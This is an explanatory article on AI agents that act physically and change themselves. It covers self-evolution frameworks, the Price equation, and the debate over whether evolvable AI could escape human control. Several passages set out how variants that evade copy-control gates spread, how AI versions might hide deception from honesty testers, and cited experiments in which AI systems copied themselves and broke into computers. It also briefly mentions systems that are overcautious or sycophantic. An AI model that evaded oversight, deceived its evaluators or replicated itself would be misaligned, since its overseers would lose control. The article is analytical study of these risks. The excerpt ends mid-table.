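# AI agents that act in the physical world and evolve on their own: the combined risks

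## What it means for an AI agent to act and to evolve

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with limited human direction. Many agents work only with software, where they write code, fill in forms or search the web. Others affect the physical world by driving cars, steering robot arms, or sending orders to machines and people. Researchers have also begun to build agents that change themselves after release by rewriting their memory, tools or code, or by adjusting their underlying model.

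Most research has studied these two abilities separately. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, surveyed work on robots that improve themselves after delivery. They found one literature on robots that assumes learning ends before release, and another on self-changing agents that have no body. Researchers have therefore only recently begun to ask what happens when one system does both, and whether the combination carries dangers that neither ability has alone. The debate is also confused because "evolve" is used with two quite different meanings.

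### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and outputs text. If a warehouse manager asks a chatbot how to stack forty boxes on a pallet, it gives an answer, but a person still has to move the boxes. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. A program gives the model a description of the situation, the model outputs an action, and the program carries it out and includes the result in the next description. This loop of observing, deciding and acting repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

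The program around an AI model, which engineers call the harness, gives the model its prompts, memory, tools and permissions. A model alone can only turn an input into an output, so the harness determines whether the output "move pallet 12" remains text or starts a forklift. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes an agent in similar terms, as a model, a context made up of prompt and memory, a set of tools, and a structure that connects them. Such an agent works through a sequence of observations and actions, and receives some feedback at the end of each task.

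Definitions of "agent" vary, and companies use the word loosely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems on five levels by how much control the model has over what a program does. In a warehouse, a model at the lowest level might write the text on a shipping label, which doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second level, it picks between two fixed procedures, say one for fragile goods and one for the rest. At the third, it chooses a tool and its settings (lift this box, to this height), and at the fourth it also chooses the next step and when to stop. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code, and the paper lists the system alone as being in control. Such an agent could write code that alters its own harness, if its permissions allow it.

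A physical action is any action that changes the material world, and an agent can take one in three ways. It may have a body of its own, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a humanoid, in which case researchers call it an embodied agent. It may control machinery connected to it, such as a conveyor belt or a heating system. Or it may direct people and services, by ordering a delivery or telling a forklift driver which aisle to clear. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists robots and "institutional workflows" alongside web browsers and cloud computers as ways an agent can reach its environment. That grouping seems right, because a mistaken order to a human driver can lead to a dropped pallet just as a mistaken command to a gripper can, although the driver may notice the mistake and refuse.

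### From an instruction to a movement

An AI agent can have a body of its own, such as a robot arm on a wheeled base that stacks boxes on pallets. Many recent robots of this kind run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs robot movements.

Suppose the instruction is "put the blue box on the pallet". Software cuts the camera image into small patches and turns each patch, and each piece of the sentence, into a list of numbers. The network processes these numbers together, so that the words "blue box" affect how much weight it gives to the patches where the blue box appears. It outputs another list of numbers that specifies how far to shift the gripper in each direction, how far to turn it, and whether to close it. A conventional controller converts those into commands for the motors. The arm moves a little, the camera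 takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

To train the network, developers usually begin with a model that has already learned to connect words and pictures from large collections of both. They then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, so that it learns which movement goes with which picture and instruction. Nguyen and colleagues mention two designs for generating movements. An autoregressive model generates a movement piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates words. A flow-based model starts from random numbers and refines them over a few steps into a short, smooth stretch of motion. For longer jobs, such as emptying a truck, a separate planner (often also a language model) breaks the work into instructions short enough for the movement model.

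The robot's movement is roughly the network's estimate of what a human demonstrator would have done next. Because nobody writes a rule for handling boxes, a developer cannot simply look up what the robot will do with a box unlike any in the recordings.

In its first form, the warehouse robot runs software that its developer trained and then froze before delivery. The robot responds to each new picture, but its software stays fixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that most humanoid systems are still like this, and that their performance can decline as their tasks, surroundings and hardware change.

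### When an agent changes itself

Now suppose the supplier switches to slicker cardboard and the robot starts to drop boxes. The usual remedy is retraining. The developer collects records of the failures, and engineers choose the useful ones, train a new version of the model, test it and send it out with the next update. Retraining changes the robot, but people choose the data, the method and the date.

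In its second form, the robot does more of this work. After several dropped boxes, software on board marks the slick cardboard as a problem. The robot tries other grips during a quiet hour, finds that a lower and slower one holds, and stores that grip for use from then on. This is self-evolution: lasting change that a system makes to itself from its own experience, on its own initiative. Gao and colleagues proposed three criteria for it, and Nguyen and colleagues adapted them for robots:

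- The change is driven by experience. It comes from the agent's own attempts, from data it has generated or from feedback on its work, and it addresses a particular weakness.
- It is persistent. A robot that tightens its grip during one lift and keeps nothing of the adjustment has not evolved.
- It is autonomous. The system has some means of starting its own exploration, reflection or reconfiguration, even if it also uses data that people collected.

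Gao and colleagues distinguish self-evolution from retraining by where the autonomy lies. The algorithm doesn't help to tell them apart, because an engineer and a self-changing robot might use exactly the same method to adjust the same network. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) draws a related distinction between adapting behaviour within a given system and modifying the system that produces the behaviour.

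The autonomy criterion is the loosest of the three. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "passive self-evolution" for changes triggered only by outside data and control, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires self-initiated change. Gao and colleagues set no strict threshold either. They deliberately include early, partial forms and describe fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration rather than the norm. The strict sense is more useful here because the interest in risk comes mostly from changes that no person started or approved. Readers of this literature should still expect to find the label "self-evolving" on systems that engineers supervise closely.

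### Five parts and two loops

What exactly changes when a robot changes itself? Nguyen and colleagues describe a deployed robot by a state, written s, with five parts.

| Part | What it covers | In the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (π) | The rule that turns observations into movements | The network that guides the gripper |
| Perception (Φ) | The software that turns sensor data into a usable description | Finding the edges of a box in a camera image |
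| Memory (M) | Stored skills, past experience and learned predictions of what will happen | A grip for each kind of cardboard |
| Workflow (W) | The planning and ordering of steps | Heavy boxes first, light ones on top |
| Body (B) | The body as the software represents it: calibration, shape, sensors and motors | Arm length, gripper strength, wear in the wrist |

Software agents have counterparts to the first four parts but not to the body. The body also differs from the other parts because the software holds a description of the hardware, not the hardware itself. Feng and colleagues distinguish between a robot updating its internal model of its arm and the arm itself changing. Wear in the wrist joint, for example, changes the arm whether or not the robot updates its model, and is one form of what engineers call body drift.

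The robot lives in two loops. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the five parts stay as they are and the robot acts: it looks, grips, lifts, places. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, accumulated experience changes the parts themselves. Nguyen and colleagues write one turn of the slow loop as

s(τ+1) = E( s(τ), e(τ), θ(τ) )

The Greek letter τ (tau) counts turns of the slow loop, so s(τ) is the robot's current state and s(τ+1) is its next one. The term e(τ) is the experience gathered since delivery, which covers every lift, dropped box and correction from a worker. The evolution operator E is whatever procedure turns the old state and the experience into a new state, and θ(τ) (theta) is that procedure's settings. In the warehouse, these might be how many dropped boxes trigger a search for a new grip and how many successful trials a grip needs before the robot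 stores it.

Those settings can change too, by a second and slower rule:

θ(τ+1) = F( θ(τ), e(τ) )

Here F adjusts how the robot learns. If it lowers the number of trials from fifty to five, every later change gets a tenth of the testing. An inspector who looked only at the robot's current grips would miss this.

The formula requires an engineer to state which part an update changes. It doesn't predict how a robot will change, since E can be almost anything, from adding one line to a skill library to retraining the whole policy. Nguyen and colleagues stress that the parts are coupled, so a new grip in memory may require a change of policy, which may in turn disrupt a stacking plan that relied on the old policy.

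They also define what the slow loop should maximise over the robot's life, which is the useful work the robot does minus two penalties. The "plasticity" penalty grows when the robot changes faster than anyone can verify the changes. The "stability" penalty grows when the robot loses skills it already had, for example when it learns to handle slick cardboard but forgets how to handle glass. At every step, the state must also stay within a region that the designers have defined as safe. An admissible update is a change the robot makes to itself that passes stated safety conditions before it takes effect.

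Feng and colleagues count five kinds of change in software and one in hardware, and say that no existing system combines all of them autonomously. They call their scheme a vision rather than a review of mature technology. Individual capabilities, such as recalibration and recovery from damage, do exist.

### A population of copies

So far "evolution" has meant change in a single robot. In biology, it means change in a population, which happens because some variants leave more descendants than others. Either process can occur without the other. A robot can rewrite itself for years without anyone copying it, and a company can copy some versions of its robot software and discard others even if the software never changes itself.

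In its third form, the warehouse robot is one of a fleet of 1,000. From time to time, the company reloads every machine with software copied from within the fleet. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention, or heredity), and some variants must spread faster than others (differences in success). The fleet meets all three if some robots use the lower grip, copies keep the original's grip, and the company copies robots with the lower grip more often.

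Even a small difference in how often variants are copied can spread one of them through the fleet. Suppose ten of the 1,000 robots use the lower grip, and at each reload each of them leaves on average 1.1 times as many copies as a robot that doesn't. After about 48 reloads, half the fleet uses the lower grip. If each leaves twice as many copies, the lower grip reaches a majority in seven reloads. A selection pressure is anything that makes some variants more likely than others to be kept or copied. Here, it is the company's dislike of dropped boxes.

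Hendrycks points out that retention requires only some similarity between one version and the next, not biological reproduction. A rival's robot that learned the grip by imitation would count, as would a new model that engineers trained from scratch with the old data and design. For Rana and Singh, the question to ask about an AI system is whether it can become a lineage, meaning a succession of versions in which each inherits traits from an earlier one.

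Self-change and selection can also work together, which changes the speed of the whole process. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare three cases. Under Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and adaptation comes only from selection. Under what Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Animals mostly cannot do this through their genes, but software does it whenever someone copies a robot's memory. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals also produce several variants of themselves, test them, keep the best and decide how many to try.

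Their set-up fits the warehouse well enough. Imagine that each month is either damp or dry, that the low grip works only in damp months and the high grip only in dry ones, and that the company copies only the robots whose grip worked. Let p be the chance of a damp month and f the share of a lineage that uses the low grip. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. (If every robot used the low grip, the first dry month would finish the lineage.) For any other f, the growth it loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

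p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With p at 70% and f at 50%, the loss is about 8% per generation. Lo and Zhao also ask how fast each mechanism removes such a loss after conditions change. Darwinian evolution can take arbitrarily long if the best-suited individuals are rare at the start. Inherited learning removes that dependence. Agent-directed search is fastest if learning is effective enough. But if the agents score their variants by the wrong measure, more search leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. For example, a robot might count the boxes it stacks per hour and ignore the ones it crushes. These are theorems about a very simple model with two possible actions, so the ranking is more informative than any particular speed.

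In April 2026, PNAS published *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry turned these ideas into a warning. They define "evolvable AI" (eAI) as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Such evolution is not necessarily dangerous. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. A critic of the warning writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the danger depends on what the selection pressures are and who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues base their two scenarios on the same distinction.

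In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control which variants are copied. The warehouse company is a breeder as long as its engineers compare the robots, pick the software they want and load it onto the fleet themselves.

In the ecosystem scenario, no human chooses which variants to keep, and those that persist and spread become common. This would happen in the fleet if robots passed software to one another without approval. A grip, or any other trait, would then spread simply because it was likely to be copied.

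Müller and colleagues argue that control erodes in the second case. Real arrangements may well fall between the two. Suppose the company sets up a shared library where each robot uploads new skills and automatically downloads the most popular ones. The engineers are breeders in a sense, because they built the library and can shut it down. But nobody reviews the individual skills, which spread according to their popularity among the robots. That popularity may or may not have much to do with how well the skills protect the boxes and the people who walk between them.

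## The argument from natural selection and its critics

Some researchers expect the kind of selection at work in the shared library to push AI systems in general towards traits that harm humans. The present debate goes back largely to a 2023 argument by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between states weakens the safety measures that might otherwise decide which systems survive. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, he argues, the agents of less scrupulous rivals will outcompete them.

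Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent's motive. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. The lions don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene that made males care for all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself and die out. By the same definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that they happen to understand less well. That AI counts as selfish because it has reduced human control.

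This definition is so broad that it covers the tractor, which spread from farm to farm while farmhands lost their work. Evidence that selection produces "selfish" AI would therefore not be enough to show that it produces dangerous AI. The argument also needs a reason to expect the dangerous kinds of "selfish" AI.

Hendrycks argues that the reason lies in the constraints users place on their agents. Suppose two freight companies use the same kind of agent to plan deliveries. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The less constrained agent can do everything the other can and can also break the law, so it does equally well in most weeks and better in weeks when an undetected violation is profitable. Its owner wins customers and competitors copy the set-up, so agents in general become less honest, although nobody intended this.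 An agent that only appears useful can spread in the same way as one that is useful.

Which agent spreads depends on how often companies get caught and how much they lose when they do. If fines and lost customers outweigh the gains, the law-abiding agent spreads instead. Hendrycks describes his longer version of the story as fictional and speculative, and it works better as an explanation of how this could happen than as a forecast.

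### The Price equation

Hendrycks bases the claim that evolution can happen outside biology on the Price equation, which the American geneticist George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an individual's trait value and w is the number of copies that individual leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. Δz, without the bar, is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its own copies. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of copies and trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such relation. E is an average over all individuals.

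The first term on the right is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of changes to the trait during transmission, when a copy differs from its original.

The distance a warehouse robot keeps from people matters for safety. Suppose half of a company's robots keep 100 cm away and half keep 60 cm, so the average is 80 cm. The company copies robots according to how many boxes they move per hour. Robots that pass closer to people make fewer detours, so they average 1.2 copies each, against 0.8 for the others. The average number of copies is then 1, and the covariance between distance and number of copies is −4 cm. If copying is exact, the average distance falls from 80 cm to 76 cm in one generation, even though the company selected robots only by the number of boxes they moved.

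Now suppose each robot also tunes itself, taking another 5 cm off its distance before the company copies it. The second term is then −5, and the average falls to 71 cm. Engineers can also make the second term positive. If the robots stop tuning themselves and the engineers add 4 cm to every copy's distance before loading it, the increase exactly cancels the effect of selection.

Biologists often treat the second term as zero for genes, because organisms pass them on with few errors. For agents that rewrite themselves, the second term may be larger than the first, because it includes deliberate self-changes as well as copying errors. The second term also shows why evolution needs some retention. If the copies inherited nothing and every new robot received the old average of 80 cm, the second term would be +4 and would cancel the effect of selection.

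Hendrycks stresses that the equation contains no reference to genes or biology, so it applies to software as well as to lions. He is right, but the equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population, including harmless ones. Whether selection will make AI selfish depends on the sign of a covariance in the real world, that is, on whether systems that disregard human interests leave more copies than systems that respect them. Most of the later dispute is about this empirical question, which can't be settled by algebra.

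### The case that evolvable AI is a threat

In April 2026 Müller and colleagues gave the argument a more biological form. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a standard work on the field's largest turning points. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, gives the main steps of their case. As numbered premises, they are:

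1. AI systems may soon meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution, above all through the development of agents.
2. Evolution tends to produce selfish actors, which in AI would mean systems that depart from human goals.
3. An organism does not need superior intelligence to harm or manipulate another.
4. Any control over reproduction, unless it is perfect, selects most strongly for traits that allow escape from that control.
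5. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and this makes systems better able to deceive people and escape control.
6. AI can evolve faster than organisms, because it can inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design.
7. Therefore, unless humans keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, evolvable AI may come to dominate or replace them, possibly well before it matches human intelligence.

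Müller and colleagues start from a more cautious premise than Hendrycks does. They say that genuine Darwinian evolution of AI may soon emerge, while he treats competition in today's AI market as already being natural selection.

Their example of harm without intelligence is rabies. The virus has five genes and no nervous system, yet it alters the behaviour of the mammals it infects. Infected dogs become aggressive and carry the virus in their saliva, so their bites pass it on. This effect evolved without any planning, because variants that changed their hosts in this way reached more new hosts than others did. So if software can evolve, a threshold such as "human-level intelligence" is a poor guide to when it becomes dangerous.

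However, rabies supports only a modest conclusion. It kills tens of thousands of people a year but has never threatened the human species, even though it had a very long time to adapt to mammals. To get from harm to catastrophe, the three authors add that AI systems and humans depend on some of the same resources, so an efficiently self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert what people need to survive. This would follow if nothing limited the system's growth. Most populations in nature do face limits, such as predators and food shortages, and how well people could impose limits on such a system is a separate question.

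The premise about breeding responds to the objection that humans have controlled the evolution of animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding has made domestic animals easier to control. Müller and colleagues say the difference depends on whether the trait being selected is linked to controllability. Breeding sheep for longer wool does not make them better at opening gates, but selecting AI systems for their scores on planning and programming tests favors abilities that would help them get past the restrictions placed on them.

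Under the Price equation, a breeder who copies individuals for one trait also changes every other trait that covaries with it. This is how the warehouse robots lost 4 cm of their safety distance. A company could bring the covariance back to zero or make it positive by counting distance as well as boxes when it chooses which robots to copy. But it would have to measure the trait it wants to protect, and a disposition to deceive is harder to measure than a distance.

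The premise about speed rests on inherited learning and deliberate search, which can make agent-directed evolution the fastest kind in Lo and Zhao's model. Rob Brooks's Open Forum article *The evolution of AI* compares the process to bacteria picking up resistance genes from quite different bacteria without waiting for the right mutation. In his scenario, a language model would predict what functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides them and add it to itself.

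Hendrycks imagines AIs being modified hundreds or thousands of times an hour, with several generations passing within minutes. That pace is conceivable for a prompt or a line in an agent's memory, which a program can rewrite in a second. It is much less plausible for the underlying model, since training a large one takes weeks or months and a great deal of hardware. Selection also requires each generation to last long enough for better variants to leave more copies than worse ones.

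### Why imperfect control favours escape

The premise about control is the least intuitive of the seven, but simple arithmetic illustrates it. Suppose agents can copy themselves, but every copy must pass a gate, such as an automatic check that deletes unapproved copies. One in ten ordinary copies passes. One variant, which starts as a millionth of the population, has a trait that gets all its copies through.

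In each generation the ratio of evaders to ordinary agents grows tenfold. It goes from one in a million to one in 100,000, then to one in 10,000, and after six generations the two groups are equally large. If the gate lets through half the ordinary copies, the ratio only doubles each time, and the evaders need about twenty generations. In general, if the gate lets through a share q of ordinary copies and the evaders start as a very small share p, the number of generations until they make up half the population is about

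n = log(1/p) / log(1/q)

For a variant that starts at one in a million, this gives:

| Share of ordinary copies that pass the gate | Generations until evaders are half the population |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 1,375 |
| 90% | about 131 |
| 50% | about 20 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 3 |

Stricter gates let evaders take over faster, because they remove more of the evaders' competitors. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and pests to pesticides, by the same mechanism, as Müller and colleagues note.

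The calculation assumes that at least one evader already exists and that all its copies inherit the trait. It also assumes that the gate never changes, that nobody notices evaders' growing share of the population, and that evasion takes no effort, so evaders attempt as many copies as other agents do. Some of these assumptions matter a lot. If evasion takes so much effort that evaders make only half as many copies, they need nine generations instead of six. If engineers find and close the gap after three generations, evaders are still only one agent in a thousand when they lose their advantage.

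The assumption that an evader already exists matters most, because a strict gate also reduces the supply of new variants. Suppose a million agents each attempt ten copies per generation, and one attempt in a billion produces an evader by chance. If the gate passes one copy in ten, the population stays steady and makes ten million attempts per generation. After 100 generations, it has made a billion attempts, and the chance that at least one produced an evader is about 63%. If the gate passes one copy in 100, the population shrinks tenfold each generation and dies out after about 11 million attempts, with about a 1% chance that any of them produced an evader. The stricter gate makes a takeover much less likely, but faster if an evader does appear.

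So control can work without being perfect. Doctors often rely on imperfect control. *Resistance potentiators*, a paper on how bacteria become resistant, calls antibiotic resistance inevitable but notes that treatments such as combination therapy have reduced its emergence. The equivalent for AI would be two gates that work in different ways. If each gate passes one ordinary copy in ten, an agent that evades only one gate still loses nine copies in ten at the other. If it and its descendants each attempt ten copies per generation, their numbers can hold steady but cannot grow.

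This reassuring result may not hold for AI agents, because it assumes that the gap is found by chance. A bacterium can't study the antibiotic, but an agent that can read documentation and test its surroundings might look for the gap deliberately. A small population with few attempts would then offer much less protection. Experiments are needed to find out how well agents can do this, since evolutionary theory offers little help.

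### Domestication and blind selection

The most detailed criticism comes from the philosophers Maarten Boudry, who also wrote the Quillette essay, and Simon Friederich. In *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), they accept that evolutionary principles can apply to AI but deny that selfishness follows. For example, wolves and dogs both evolved, but dogs are generally safer to live with.

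The difference is who controls reproduction. Human control of reproduction has been the usual definition of domestication since the nineteenth century, according to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, a study of Darwin's work. Breeders put down dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, as an article at Human Progress points out. The same article calls house cats only partly domesticated because most roam freely. In terms of the Price equation, dog breeders have kept the covariance between aggression towards people and number of offspring negative for a very long time.

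Control over reproduction therefore comes in degrees, and so does evolution. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry relies on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully offspring inherit traits and how far success depends on an individual's features rather than luck. A population of bacteria scores high on most of these and is a textbook case of Darwinian evolution. Other populations meet Lewontin's three conditions only weakly, and there is less reason to expect them to develop the traits that natural selection produced in animals.

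One objection is that artificial selection is simply natural selection with humans as the environment, a view the philosopher Robert Brandon took in a remark that *The causes of COVID-19* quotes. The disagreement is largely about words, since the Price equation describes both processes equally well. The factual question is which traits the selectors favour.

Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, customers and regulators select current AI systems, and that they want systems that are helpful and obedient. They have succeeded so well that the systems can be annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. Sycophancy fits his case less well than the other traits. A system that flatters its users spreads because they like it, whether or not it serves them, which is close to Hendrycks's point about systems that merely appear useful.

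Boudry also does not accept that greater cognitive ability brings a wish to escape. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and machines that beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than their predecessors. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, similarly criticizes much speculation about advanced AI for assuming that machines will behave like organisms. The paper argues that evolution gave organisms the goal of reproduction, whereas engineers built machines, which have a quite different history.

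Chess is a favourable example for this side because a chess program can only choose moves, so extra skill gives it no influence over who copies it or switches it off. A general agent that writes code and handles passwords, however, does its job with the same skills it would need to evade a control. This doesn't give the agent a motive to escape, but Müller and colleagues' argument about selection requires only that some variants get past the gate more often than others, whatever their motives.

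### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 PNAS published Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, not feral*, a condensed version of his essay about the brooms, which takes its title from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thought that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. They answered him in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and he continued the argument on his own website in *What Does AI Want?*

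Anyone can download and modify an open-weight AI model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters. Müller and colleagues say that selection by so many users looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", in a passage Boudry quotes from the original paper. Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without much thought, and they bred dogs in many different directions because they wanted different things. He expects the same diversity to make a single selfish type of AI less likely.

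The authors also fear that later users will undo the developer's work, for example by selecting for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry regards this as still breeding, done by people with bad or selfish purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that evolution adds little to the explanation in such cases. But the protection he sees in diversity depends on what the breeders want. If users who agree on nothing else all prefer agents that get past filters, their separate choices will all select for evasion. Researchers could study this by comparing the most downloaded modified models with the originals.

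Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, their makers can evaluate only their behavior (the phenotype, in biological terms), not their inner workings, and such testing may miss rare catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues also see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easy it is to control. Boudry accepts that testing only behavior carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders managed well enough for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

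The statistics of rare failures support the three authors. If a system completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A fleet that performs a million lifts a day could then fail about 300 times a day. Dog breeders could tolerate hidden flaws because each dog was different and could bite only a few people before its owner stopped breeding from it, but a flaw in copied software is present in every copy at once. Whether usefulness and controllability conflict is a separate, empirical question. Boudry cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who found that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. This is evidence against the trade-off if the tests measure alignment, but much weaker evidence if more capable systems are simply better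 at passing tests.

**Deception.** According to the reply, deception gives AI systems leverage over humans, whether it evolved or came from training, and they could use it to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. Even a moth with false eyes on its wings meets this condition, because its genes spread if the trick works. Boudry argues that a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He says models have learned from human writing and produce deceptive text where a story seems to call for it.

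This is a fair description of one model answering one user. It is less convincing for a series of versions, because the developer decides which version to release and build on partly by testing its honesty, so a version's future depends partly on whether it fools the testers. Boudry also argues that laboratories retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's chances. But laboratories can only correct the deception they detect. If versions differ in how well they hide deception, and their successors inherit the difference, the arithmetic of the gate applies to honesty tests too. The effect depends on how much deception testers catch and how reliably successors inherit the rest. Both are measurable in principle, but neither side offers a figure for either.

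Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close the danger is. Boudry holds that a drive for dominance would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and no AI system has such a history. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities but argue that the abilities make a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry's rejoinder does not discuss these experiments.

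Boudry's figure of thousands of generations and the gate calculation's figure of six don't contradict each other, because they refer to different things. Boudry estimates how long blind selection needs to build a complex trait, such as a general drive for self-preservation. The gate calculation shows how quickly a trait can spread once some variant has it. If training can supply the ability to copy and evade, selection only has to spread it. This is the strongest part of the reply, but it makes the result depend on what those experiments actually demonstrated. An agent that can copy itself when a researcher sets up the test is still far from a population that maintains itself for many generations while people try to delete it.

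The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". KVAB (2026), the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, explains the phrase as an accident in which AI agents endanger the world and nobody can stop them quickly. Boudry objected that the Covid virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. The authors replied that he had misread them, and that the similarity lay in a failure to act on known routes of infection. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. That dispute matters little, because the authors' reply is about how governments prepare for a dangerous replicator and doesn't address his objection about how one comes to exist.

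Boudry thinks some AI systems will plausibly end up reproducing in the wild, by accident or because someone releases them, and he agrees that it would then be very hard to remove them all. He expects a long contest with no final winner, as with computer viruses, which have circulated for decades without truly catastrophic results. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and that people would have well-behaved AI systems to help them.

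The comparison with parasites is weaker than it looks, because a parasite that kills every host dies with them, while a competitor for the same resources can survive without its rivals. Boudry himself mentions early humans, who drove several large animal species to extinction, as an exception. For now, AI systems are closer to parasites than to competitors because they depend on people to run the power stations and replace the hardware. How long that will last is also an empirical question, but neither evolutionary theory nor the history of computer viruses can settle it.

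**Precaution.** Müller and colleagues invoke the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go considerably further, arguing that where the collapse of society is a possible outcome, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This drops the condition that measures be cost-effective. Boudry points out that precaution can also cause harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and opposition to genetically modified rice for blindness from vitamin A deficiency. He allows for a narrower rule against risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

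This last dispute is about values, so better data would not end it. It matters less in practice than the tone of the exchange suggests, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, one of the measures the authors want. The two sides differ over whether today's methods of AI development already lead toward such agents. Rana and Singh observe that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to apply until someone defines measurable thresholds for it. Without them, neither side can show that the other has misclassified a given system.

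### A joint evolutionary individual

Both sides assume that humans and AI remain separate parties, one of which controls or exploits the other. Rainey and Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), propose an alternative that they call more speculative. Separate entities have combined into a new kind of individual several times in the history of life, as when ancient microbes merged into the complex cell and single cells later formed multicellular bodies. Rainey and Hochberg argue that humans and AI could become so interdependent that selection would act on the combination as a whole. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, an earlier paper, sets a demanding test for this, requiring a clearly defined higher-level unit of selection as well as new ways of storing and transmitting information. A person who consults a chatbot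 every day doesn't meet that test. The idea would apply if groups of people together with their AI systems competed with other such groups, and the successful groups produced more like themselves. Humans might then lose independence, as cells did when they became parts of bodies, even though they hadn't lost a contest with AI. A release at the science news service idw notes that many of these transitions involved a loss of autonomy. It adds that the outcome for humans will depend less on the technology than on how governments and other institutions shape the relationship.

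## Why acting and evolving together pose different risks from either alone

The argument from natural selection depends on how systems copy and change, so it applies equally to chatbots and robots. It does not show whether physical action makes evolution more dangerous, or vice versa.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks by layers of ability, with perception at the centre, followed by reasoning, planning and movement, and with memory, tool use and self-evolution on the outside. Each layer adds its own risks, and a fault in one can spread to others. For example, a robot that mistakes a worker's leg for a box may plan a route through it and, if it has memory, may then store that route. The layers explain why a self-changing robot has more ways to fail than a simpler machine, but they don't show that acting and evolving make each other riskier.

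### Four cases compared

Imagine that the warehouse company could buy any of four systems.

| System | What can go wrong | Who notices | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chatbot | It gives bad advice on stacking a pallet | The manager who reads the advice, if she knows enough | The advice, until someone acts on it |
| Fixed robot | It drops a box or hits a worker | Workers nearby, usually at once | The software, but not the damage |
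| Self-changing chatbot | It stores a bad lesson, and its advice gets worse over months | Perhaps nobody, unless someone compares old and new answers | The change, if the company kept an earlier version |
| Self-changing robot | It learns a faster route that passes too close to people | Perhaps nobody, until a near miss or an injury | The change, if the company kept an earlier version and can reach every copy, but not the injury |

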